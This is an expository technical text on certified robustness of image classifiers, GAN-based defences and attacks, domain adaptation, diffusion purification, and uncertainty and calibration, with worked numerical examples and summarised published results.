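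### Bounds that pass through the network

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the network's answer on a given image. Bound propagation produces one by tracking the range of values that each neuron can take. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network outputs "stop" if h₁ − h₂ is positive. Here the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table shows how the ranges change through the network for two L-infinity budgets.

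| Quantity | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| h₁ − h₂, from the ranges above | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| h₁ − h₂, true range | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

With a budget of 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.2, so the answer is certain to stay "stop". With a budget of 0.2, the calculated range includes negative scores, so the method cannot certify the answer, even though no permitted change would alter it. The range is too wide because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the highest h₂, which requires a high x₁. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

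An exact method avoids the slack by treating each uncertain ReLU neuron as two cases, on and off. In the example only h₂ is uncertain, so two cases are enough, but fifty uncertain neurons could require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Training can tighten the looser bounds, but one such method, cited in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), constrained networks so heavily that many of their filters became zero.

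### Networks with a known slope

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's scores can change, so it turns the gap between the two highest scores into a certificate. For L2 changes, the answer cannot change within the radius

R = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

This takes one pass through the network. Getting a small L is difficult. For AlexNet, whose upper bound on L is about 790,000, even a lead of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change, which keeps L at 1 or below, and train them to produce large leads. Brau and colleagues compared such a network with an ordinary ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's lead was 10.2, but it vanished within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24.

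Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier f, including a transformer, because it never looks inside. It builds a new classifier g that adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that f gives most often:

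g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is an independent normal draw for every pixel value, with standard deviation σ. If the most likely class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then g gives the same answer for every change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For noise of 0.5 and a winning probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

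Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the classifier that would lose votes fastest as the image moves. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. For noise to leave 90% of the votes on one side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. Moving the image 0.3 towards the boundary cuts the share of votes to 75%, and moving it 0.64 cuts the share to 50%. No other classifier that starts with 90% of the votes can lose its majority within a shorter distance. They also proved that the share of votes alone cannot justify a larger radius.

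Nobody can compute the winning probability of a deep network exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, certifying one image took four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on its true probability that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
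4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the label may have won the first vote by chance. At the same rate of agreement, a larger sample certifies a larger radius. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.775, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of no more than about 3.8σ.

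More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. The classifier also has to train on noisy images, since ordinary training doesn't include them. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies. The faster procedure abstained on 12% of ordinary images, and an attacker can make it abstain much more often, even within the certified radius, by choosing a change that leaves the vote nearly tied.

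### Certified results

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a sample of 500 images and certified correct answers for 49% of them at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

Later versions pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves on this by preparing the classifier for differences between cleaned and original pictures. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy than earlier diffusion-based smoothing and cuts the time per ImageNet picture to 53 seconds with 10,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula,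 making certification almost ten times faster than with standard smoothing.

Lipschitz networks have also become practical on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion parameters and reported the best certified results so far for this approach:

| Images | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
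| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network was trained on extra generated images, and the two ImageNet rows come from networks tuned for different radii. At a radius of 1.0, the Lipschitz result of 22.4% is still below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019. But a Lipschitz certificate is certain and needs only one pass through the network, while each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong. With the settings of Cohen and colleagues, up to 10 in 10,000 certificates could be false on average.

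Certified accuracy remains far below accuracy under attack. The leading network for L2 changes on CIFAR-10 scores about 85% under attack at a budget of 0.5, compared with the 55.8% certified at 0.42. The two figures come from different networks, so nobody can tell from them how much of the gap is due to attacks missing changes that would fool the network and how much is due to the limits of the proofs.

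### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes specified in it, and the certified radii are small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting each by 1/255 of its range is an L2 change of 1.52, which exceeds a radius of 1.0. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that smoothing's certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. Visible changes can be much larger. Turning one white pixel black is a change of 1.73, and covering 100 white pixels with a black sticker is a change of 17.3. Fog or a rotated camera can alter nearly every value.

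A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the image. A classifier that answers "stop" to everything has an infinite certified radius on every image. Certified accuracy corrects for this by counting only correct answers, but that requires labels, which a car on the road doesn't have.

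An image unlike the training data, such as an unknown type of sign, can also receive a large certified radius. The radius depends on the gap between the classes' scores or votes, which can be large whatever the image shows. Certified accuracy is measured on test images and does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

A certificate with too large a radius can guarantee an error. For example, a certificate of radius 4 around an image of a handwritten 9 could cover a version with part of the stroke erased, so that the digit is now a 4. The certificate would then prove that the network still classifies the altered image as a 9.

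Finally, a proof about exact numbers may not hold for a program that rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found serious flaws in one certifier's published code. In one demonstration, the certifier rated a network robust on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples were common within that distance. A related fault affects the standard method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops at 0.8 when the true value is 1, every certified radius is 25% too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this error.

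## Generative adversarial networks and their uses for robustness

Attacks and certificates concern changes to a given image, whereas a generative adversarial network (GAN) creates new images. Its generator, G, is a network that turns a list of random numbers, z, into an artificial image, G(z). Its discriminator, D, is a second network that takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Researchers invented GANs to produce realistic data and only later tried them as tools for robustness.

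A discriminator is useful when a task has many correct answers. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) gives the example of predicting the next frame of a video of a turning head. A network trained to minimise squared error produces a blur, because an average of the possible frames has a lower expected error than any one of them. A discriminator can easily distinguish a blur from a real frame, so training against a discriminator pushes the network towards a single sharp possibility.

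### The value function and the training loop

Both networks train on the same quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = Eₓ[ log D(x) ] + E_z[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Suppose D outputs 0.9 for a real image and 0.2 for a generated one. Then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33. If the generator improves until D outputs 0.6 for its image, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or −1.02.

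In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of random lists z, and generate an image from each z.
2. Hold the generator fixed and move the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that raises V. Repeat the first two steps k times.
3. Draw new lists z, hold the discriminator fixed and move the generator's weights a small step in the direction that lowers V.

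They used k = 1, which requires the least computation. They also trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, so the slope of V is almost zero for the generator. The new objective fixes this. If D outputs 0.01 for a generated image, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score has size 0.99 under the new objective and 0.01 under the old one.

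### The best discriminator and the equilibrium

Let p_data(x) be the density of real images at x and p_g(x) the density of generated ones. The contribution of x to the value function is

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x))

This is largest where its slope with respect to D(x) is zero, which happens when p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the optimal discriminator:

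D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

At a point where the real density is 0.3 and the generated density is 0.1, the discriminator's best output is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, because in an equal mixture of real and generated images, three quarters of those near that point would be real.

Substituting D* into V leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. With the best discriminator, the lowest possible value of V is therefore −log 4, about −1.386, and the generator reaches it only by reproducing the real distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every image, so V is log ½ + log ½. V reaches its maximum of 0 when real and generated images never overlap, because the discriminator can then separate them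 perfectly.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that p_g converges to p_data if each update to p_g is small and the discriminator reaches its optimum after every update. For a fixed discriminator, V is linear in p_g, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

### Why the proof does not cover real networks

The proof assumes that training can adjust the density p_g separately at every point. In practice, training adjusts the generator's weights, and changing one weight changes the density at many points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this creates multiple critical points, where training can stop short of the best solution, and relied on the good performance of such networks in practice. Classical min-max theory also requires the objective to be convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, but *Statistical inference for generative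 adversarial networks and other minimax problems* (2021) notes that in GAN applications it is generally neither. The discriminator also takes only a few steps per round, so it does not reach its optimum.

Gradient training can fail to converge even in a very simple game. Suppose one player adjusts x to lower the product x·y, while the other adjusts y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but if the players take turns making small gradient steps, they circle that point indefinitely without getting closer.

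In *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, Barnett (2018) explains that the guarantees for idealised GANs have no equivalent for neural networks. He also analyses mode collapse, a common failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. He proves that against a fixed, continuous discriminator, the best generator turns every z into the same image, one that the discriminator scores highest. For example, if a discriminator gives one particular handwritten 1 a score of 0.8 and every other image a lower score, a generator lowers V the most by always producing that 1. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator can switch to another digit. Barnett reproduces a 2016 experiment in which the data formed several clusters and the generator cycled between them, producing one at a time. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned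 against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and others introduced the Wasserstein GAN, which removes the logarithms from V and limits the slope of the discriminator. The generator then receives a useful gradient even when its images are far from the real ones. This makes training more stable but doesn't guarantee convergence.

### Comparison with adversarial training

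Adversarial training and GANs both solve a min-max problem, with the roles arranged differently.

| | Adversarial training | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising player | An attacker, who controls the change δ to each image | The discriminator, through its weights |
| Minimising player | The classifier, through its weights | The generator, through its weights |
| Limit on the side that does the fooling | Each altered image must stay within ε of a given original | No limit for any single image, only what the generator network can produce |
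| Ideal result | Low loss under the worst permitted change | Generated data that match the real distribution |
| Kept afterwards | The classifier | Usually the generator |

Unlike GAN training, adversarial training limits the changes made to a given input, so it directly addresses adversarial examples as they are defined. A GAN's discriminator learns to distinguish real images from wholly generated ones, and nothing in this training makes it stable under small changes to real images. At the ideal equilibrium it outputs ½ for every image, which makes it useless as a classifier. Any benefit for robustness must therefore come from using the generator or the discriminator for another purpose.

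### Cleaning images with a generator

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on clean images and placed its generator in front of a classifier. For each input x, the defence looks for the closest image that the generator can produce:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x. Since the generator has learned only from clean images, its closest output should keep the digit and lose the attacker's change. The search took 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. More steps reproduce clean digits more faithfully, but too many also reproduce the attacker's change.

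In the Defense-GAN experiments, one MNIST classifier's accuracy fell from 99.7% on clean digits to 21.7% under a one-step attack with a perturbation limit of 0.3. With Defense-GAN, its accuracy was 98.8% under that attack and 98.9% under a stronger optimisation-based attack. Adversarial training achieved 65.1% and 7.7% under the same two attacks, but the network had been trained only against one-step attacks.

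These results show a warning sign of gradient masking. The defended classifier scored 98.8% against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the defence, but 93.1% or less against an attacker who used a substitute network instead. Knowing more appeared to make the attack weaker, probably because a white-box attacker has to compute a gradient back through all 200 steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as an advantage of the defence.

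Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce adversarial examples, images very close to a real digit that the classifier labelled differently. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the defence gives no protection in principle. The actual search is imperfect and often returns a different image, so this attack failed. A second attack used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient and reduced accuracy to 55%. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence for CIFAR-10 that uses a different type of generative model, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

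A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reported a more successful attack on the defence. The attack searched the generator's outputs for an image within the budget that the classifier got wrong. It also averaged the loss over small random changes to each candidate, so that the wrong label would survive errors in the defence's own search. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with those recommended by the defence's designers. The budget is equivalent to an L2 change of about 4, more than is needed to erase the top of a 9. Some of the attacked digits may have become ambiguous or turned into other digits, in which case these scores exaggerate the defence's weakness.

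Jalal and colleagues then used the generator within adversarial training. The attacker looks for two lists, z and z′, from which the generator produces similar images that the classifier gives very different outputs, and training reduces the difference between those outputs. The attacker searches over the few numbers in each list instead of the 784 pixels of a digit. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, this method raised accuracy on MNIST under L2 attacks of size 1.5 to 96.26%, compared with 91.88% for TRADES. It needs a generator that can closely approximate every real image, which is much easier to achieve for digits than for varied photographs.

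### Generating attacks

A generator can also produce the harmful changes. In AdvGAN, a method from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, the generator receives a real image x in place of random numbers and outputs a change G(x). It trains to minimise

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

averaged over the training images. L_adv is low when the target classifier gives x + G(x) the attacker's chosen label, and L_GAN is low when a discriminator cannot tell x + G(x) from a real image. The last term penalises changes larger than c. AdvGAN therefore ties each output to a given input, which an ordinary GAN does not do.

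The main advantage of attacking a classifier with a generator is speed. Excluding training time, the generator altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. The discriminator also seems to help, since the attack's success rate on an undefended MNIST classifier fell from 98.3% to 91.1% without it. In a test with 500 comparisons, people picked the altered photograph as the more realistic one 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

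To attack a black-box classifier, Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of it from its outputs and then trained the generator against the copy. With a copy trained only on ordinary images, the attack succeeded on only 10.3% of images for a CIFAR-10 network. The success rate rose to 78.5% when they kept querying the target with the generator's latest images and updating the copy.

Adversarially trained networks resisted much better. AdvGAN took first place in a public challenge to attack the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, but the network still classified 92.76% of digits correctly under the black-box attack and 88.93% when the generator had trained against the network itself. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN succeeded on 29.5% and 20.8% of images against two networks trained on many-step attacks, compared with 22.8% and 14.9% for the fast gradient sign method. Both methods in this comparison used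 images prepared for the undefended networks, so a better-informed attacker could expect to succeed more often.

*AdvGAN++* (2019) reported higher success rates by giving the generator the target's internal features instead of the image. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) still described AdvGAN as the best black-box method in the MNIST challenge. But trained generators did not become the standard way to test defences, and none of the four attacks in AutoAttack uses one. A generator has to learn one function that works for all images, while a search can adapt to each image, and finding every weakness matters more to someone testing a defence than a generator's speed.

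Robey uses generative models to learn natural variation in the data, then trains classifiers to withstand it. This could extend adversarial training to changes such as snowfall, which no simple distance measure captures.

### Adapting a classifier to new conditions

An engineer may have plenty of labelled training data from one source, or domain, but only unlabelled data from the domain where the system will run. For example, a computer can draw thousands of labelled road signs, while a car's camera records real signs without labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) addressed this distribution shift with a method similar to a GAN, though it generates no images.

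Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of internal features, a label predictor names the class from those features, and a domain classifier guesses from the same features which domain the image came from. If θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the weights of the three parts, training solves

min over θ_f, θ_y  max over θ_d  [ L_label(θ_f, θ_y) − λ · L_domain(θ_f, θ_d) ]

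The domain classifier learns to tell the domains apart, while the feature extractor learns to produce features that prevent this. Only the labelled images contribute to L_label, but both sets contribute to L_domain. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so ordinary training software can update all three parts at once.

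The method follows from a theorem by Shai Ben-David and others. Leaving out terms that shrink as the amount of data grows, the theorem says that

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + β

where β is the smallest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on both domains. Researchers can estimate the distance as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time gives a distance of 1.8, and one that is wrong half the time gives 0.

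Ganin and colleagues compared their method with training on the source alone and with training on labelled target images, which shows how much room there was for improvement:

| Source → target | Source only | Domain-adversarial | Labelled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Drawn numbers → street-view house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
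| Street-view house numbers → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Drawn road signs → German road signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

The method did not raise accuracy above about 25% when adapting from MNIST to street-view house numbers. The gain on text was small. Over 12 tasks of judging product reviews in one category after training on another, accuracy averaged 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier.

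A weak point of the theorem is that making features match can increase β. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Suppose source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both domains correctly. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the domains overlap perfectly, but their labels are now opposite, so any classifier that does well on the source must do badly on the target.

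Matching features also causes errors when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. If features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predicted labels. Suppose half the training signs are stop signs but 90% of the signs on the road are. With matched features, a classifier that is perfect on the training domain would predict "stop" for half the road signs and misclassify at least 40% of the total. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives a case in which matching the features does worse than random guessing, although ordinary training on the source domain would have worked.

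Results on more realistic data have been mixed. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) found that domain-adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on tissue slides from different hospitals and on satellite images, even with unlabelled target data and careful tuning. The same implementation beat ordinary training on an older test that adapts models from photographs to sketches. Of the methods tested, only Noisy Student (a form of self-training) and SwAV (a form of pre-training on unlabelled images) consistently helped on the slides and satellite images. Two other self-training methods did worse than ordinary training.

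More favourably, *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reported a 9.4% gain in accuracy over a plain ResNet-50 on pictures of office objects, more than several newer methods achieved. But it used the highest target accuracy reached during training, and an engineer without target labels would not know when to stop training to get that result.

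The accuracy of domain-adversarial networks also depends heavily on pre-training. Ganin and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and reached 73.0% when adapting from Amazon product photographs to webcam pictures, compared with 64.2% without adaptation. In *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), domain-adversarial networks trained from scratch scored only 16.4% on the same task. The method remains a standard baseline, and *EmoPhone* (2026) uses it as one for recognising emotions from phone and watch data. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) calls it the canonical adversarial method for adapting text classifiers.

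### Teaching a classifier low confidence

An unknown type of road sign calls for low confidence, but ordinary training never shows the classifier an image for which low confidence is right. Kimin Lee and others proposed using a GAN to supply such images in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017). The classifier and the GAN train together. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets out, the method adds a term to the classifier's usual loss and the GAN's value function:

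β · E_z[ KL( U ‖ p(y | G(z)) ) ]

Here U is the distribution that gives every class the same probability, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's output is from U, and β is a weight. With three classes, softmax outputs of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 give a divergence of 1.62, and three equal outputs give 0.

The extra term lowers the classifier's confidence on generated images, and it also affects the generator. The GAN part of the objective pushes the generator towards images that resemble the real data, while the extra term pushes it towards images on which the classifier has low confidence. The generator therefore produces images at the edge of the training data. In a test with two clusters of points, an ordinary GAN filled the clusters and the modified one produced points around them. After training, the system treats an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's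 highest softmax output for it is below a threshold.

Lee and others found that training a classifier to have low confidence on GAN-generated images at the edge of the data worked better than training it with some real collections of unfamiliar images. The result depends on the assumption, stated in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018), that low confidence at the edge of the data will spread to everything beyond it. This cannot hold everywhere for ReLU networks, which can still become almost certain far from the training data.

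The generator may also miss parts of the boundary. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) repeated the approach on simple data and found that, even after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of it. Mode collapse would make this worse, and a set of photographs has a far larger boundary to cover than two clusters do. Later methods often train instead on real images from unrelated collections, which are easy to obtain and don't require a second network.

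### Robust classifiers that synthesise images

Robustness research has also contributed to image generation. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and others showed that an adversarially trained classifier can produce images without a generator or a discriminator. To produce an image of a dog, for example, they started with a blurry random image drawn to match the average colours and shapes of the "dog" class. They then used projected gradient descent to change the pixels so that the classifier's loss for that class fell. The same classifier could fill in missing parts of a picture, sharpen a low-resolution one or turn a rough sketch into a more realistic image.

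This is a targeted attack with a very large budget. Against an ordinary classifier, the procedure produces images that look like noise, because faint patterns are enough to change the classifier's output. Adversarial training makes such patterns unreliable, so the classifier has to depend more on features that people can see, and an attack must change those features to change the output. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training alters what a network learns, but realistic images do not prove that the network withstands every attack within its budget.

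### Diffusion models and purification

GANs dominated image generation for years. According to *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks and other minimax problems*, the original GAN paper received more than 10,000 citations in 2020 alone. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) credits GANs with first making text-to-image models possible. Diffusion models have since replaced them in most image generation. Training a diffusion model is an ordinary minimisation without an adversary, so it avoids the circling between a GAN's two networks and makes mode collapse less likely. However, a diffusion model needs many passes to produce an image, while a GAN needs one. Discriminators have remained useful for reducing the number of passes. In 2023, Axel Sauer and others used one to train a diffusion model to produce images in one to four steps.

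Diffusion models also took over the role of Defense-GAN. In 2022 Weili Nie and others introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an attacked image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and, ideally, the attacker's change. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much hides the object. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they reported about 71% accuracy under attack, well above that of most adversarially trained networks of the time.

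Like Defense-GAN, DiffPure proved less robust when re-evaluated than first reported. It is hard to evaluate because computing a gradient through its many cleaning steps takes a lot of memory, and its random noise makes any single gradient unreliable. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked it with more accurate gradients averaged over many random draws, and its accuracy fell below 50%. *Auto-ART* was later more critical of this family of defences.

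Cleaning inputs with a diffusion model has been more reliable inside randomised smoothing, where the guarantee comes from the classifier's vote over noisy copies of the input. If the cleaning works badly, the certified radius shrinks or the system abstains, but any certificate it issues is still valid.

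## Predictive uncertainty and calibration

Uncertainty quantification tries to measure predictive uncertainty, which is what remains unknown about the correct answer for a given input after the model has made its prediction. A single softmax output cannot show why a model is unsure, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the softmax probabilities match how often the model is right.

### Two reasons to be unsure

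Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. For example, a distant speed-limit sign with a smudged first digit could be a 30 or an 80, and training on thousands of similar frames would only teach the model that about half of them are 30s. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data. A model has this kind of uncertainty when it classifies a sharp picture of a sign type that appeared only twice in its training set, and more photographs of that type would help.

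The two call for different responses. A car can wait for a clearer view of the smudged sign, but the engineer has to collect more pictures of the rare one.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, use probability distributions to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A classifier that had learned the true distribution exactly would still make some errors, because two inputs with the same features can belong to different classes. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the gap between the learned distribution and the true one, which can come from too little data, wrong model assumptions or distribution shift.

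### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, the engineer needs several plausible models, M in all, each of which gives its own probabilities pₘ for the same input. If p̄ is their average, then

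- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average
- aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), the average of the entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

The table applies this to two models that choose between "30" and "80".

| First model | Second model | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
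| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.15 bits |

In the first row, the models all give the same uncertain prediction, which suggests that the picture is ambiguous. In the second, each model gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, so at least one model is wrong and could still improve. The average prediction is the same in both rows, so a single softmax output cannot distinguish the two cases.

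*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the formula to 1956 work on the design of experiments. The formula became the standard definition in deep learning after Yarin Gal and others used it in 2017. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain the several models or try to do without them.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

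P( Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p ) = p for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the stated confidence. No finite test set has enough answers at every exact confidence to check this. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the n answers:

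ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · | accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ) |

Suppose a classifier labels 100 signs, with 95% confidence for 60 of them and 60% confidence for the rest.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The classifier's expected calibration error is 0.09. All of it comes from the confident answers, which are wrong four times as often as their confidence implies.

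Calibration errors can cancel within a bin. If half the answers in a bin have 65% confidence and 75% accuracy, and the other half have 75% confidence and 65% accuracy, average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, and the bin adds nothing to the measured calibration error. In the same way, a classifier can be overconfident in fog and underconfident in sunshine and still look calibrated on a mixture of the two.

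Even perfect calibration is a weak requirement. Suppose 70% of the signs on a road show speed limits, and a classifier labels every image "speed limit" with 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero because it is right 70% of the time, but its confidence is the same for every sign, so it doesn't indicate which predictions are more likely to be wrong.

A proper scoring rule gives its best expected score only to the true probabilities, so it rewards predictions for being informative as well as calibrated. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. A classifier that gives every sign the base rate, a 70% chance of "speed limit", is calibrated but scores 0.21. A classifier that gives 95% to two thirds of the signs and 20% to the others, and is calibrated at both levels, scores 0.085. Cross-entropy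 is also a proper scoring rule, so ordinary training encourages calibrated probabilities on the training data.

### Temperature scaling

Networks trained with cross-entropy are often poorly calibrated on new data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error of 4.85% for LeNet, a small older design, and 16.53% for ResNet-110, a more accurate network with 110 layers. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training cross-entropy further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images rose because the predicted probabilities got worse.

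Temperature scaling corrects this after training:

1. Set aside some labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. Keep the weights fixed, and find the number T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those images when it divides all the scores.
3. Divide the scores of every new image by T before the softmax step.

Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 94.7%. With T = 2 they become 2.5, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 76.6%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label and the accuracy do too. Finding T takes a fraction of a second. These are some of the calibration errors that Guo and colleagues measured:

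| Data | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
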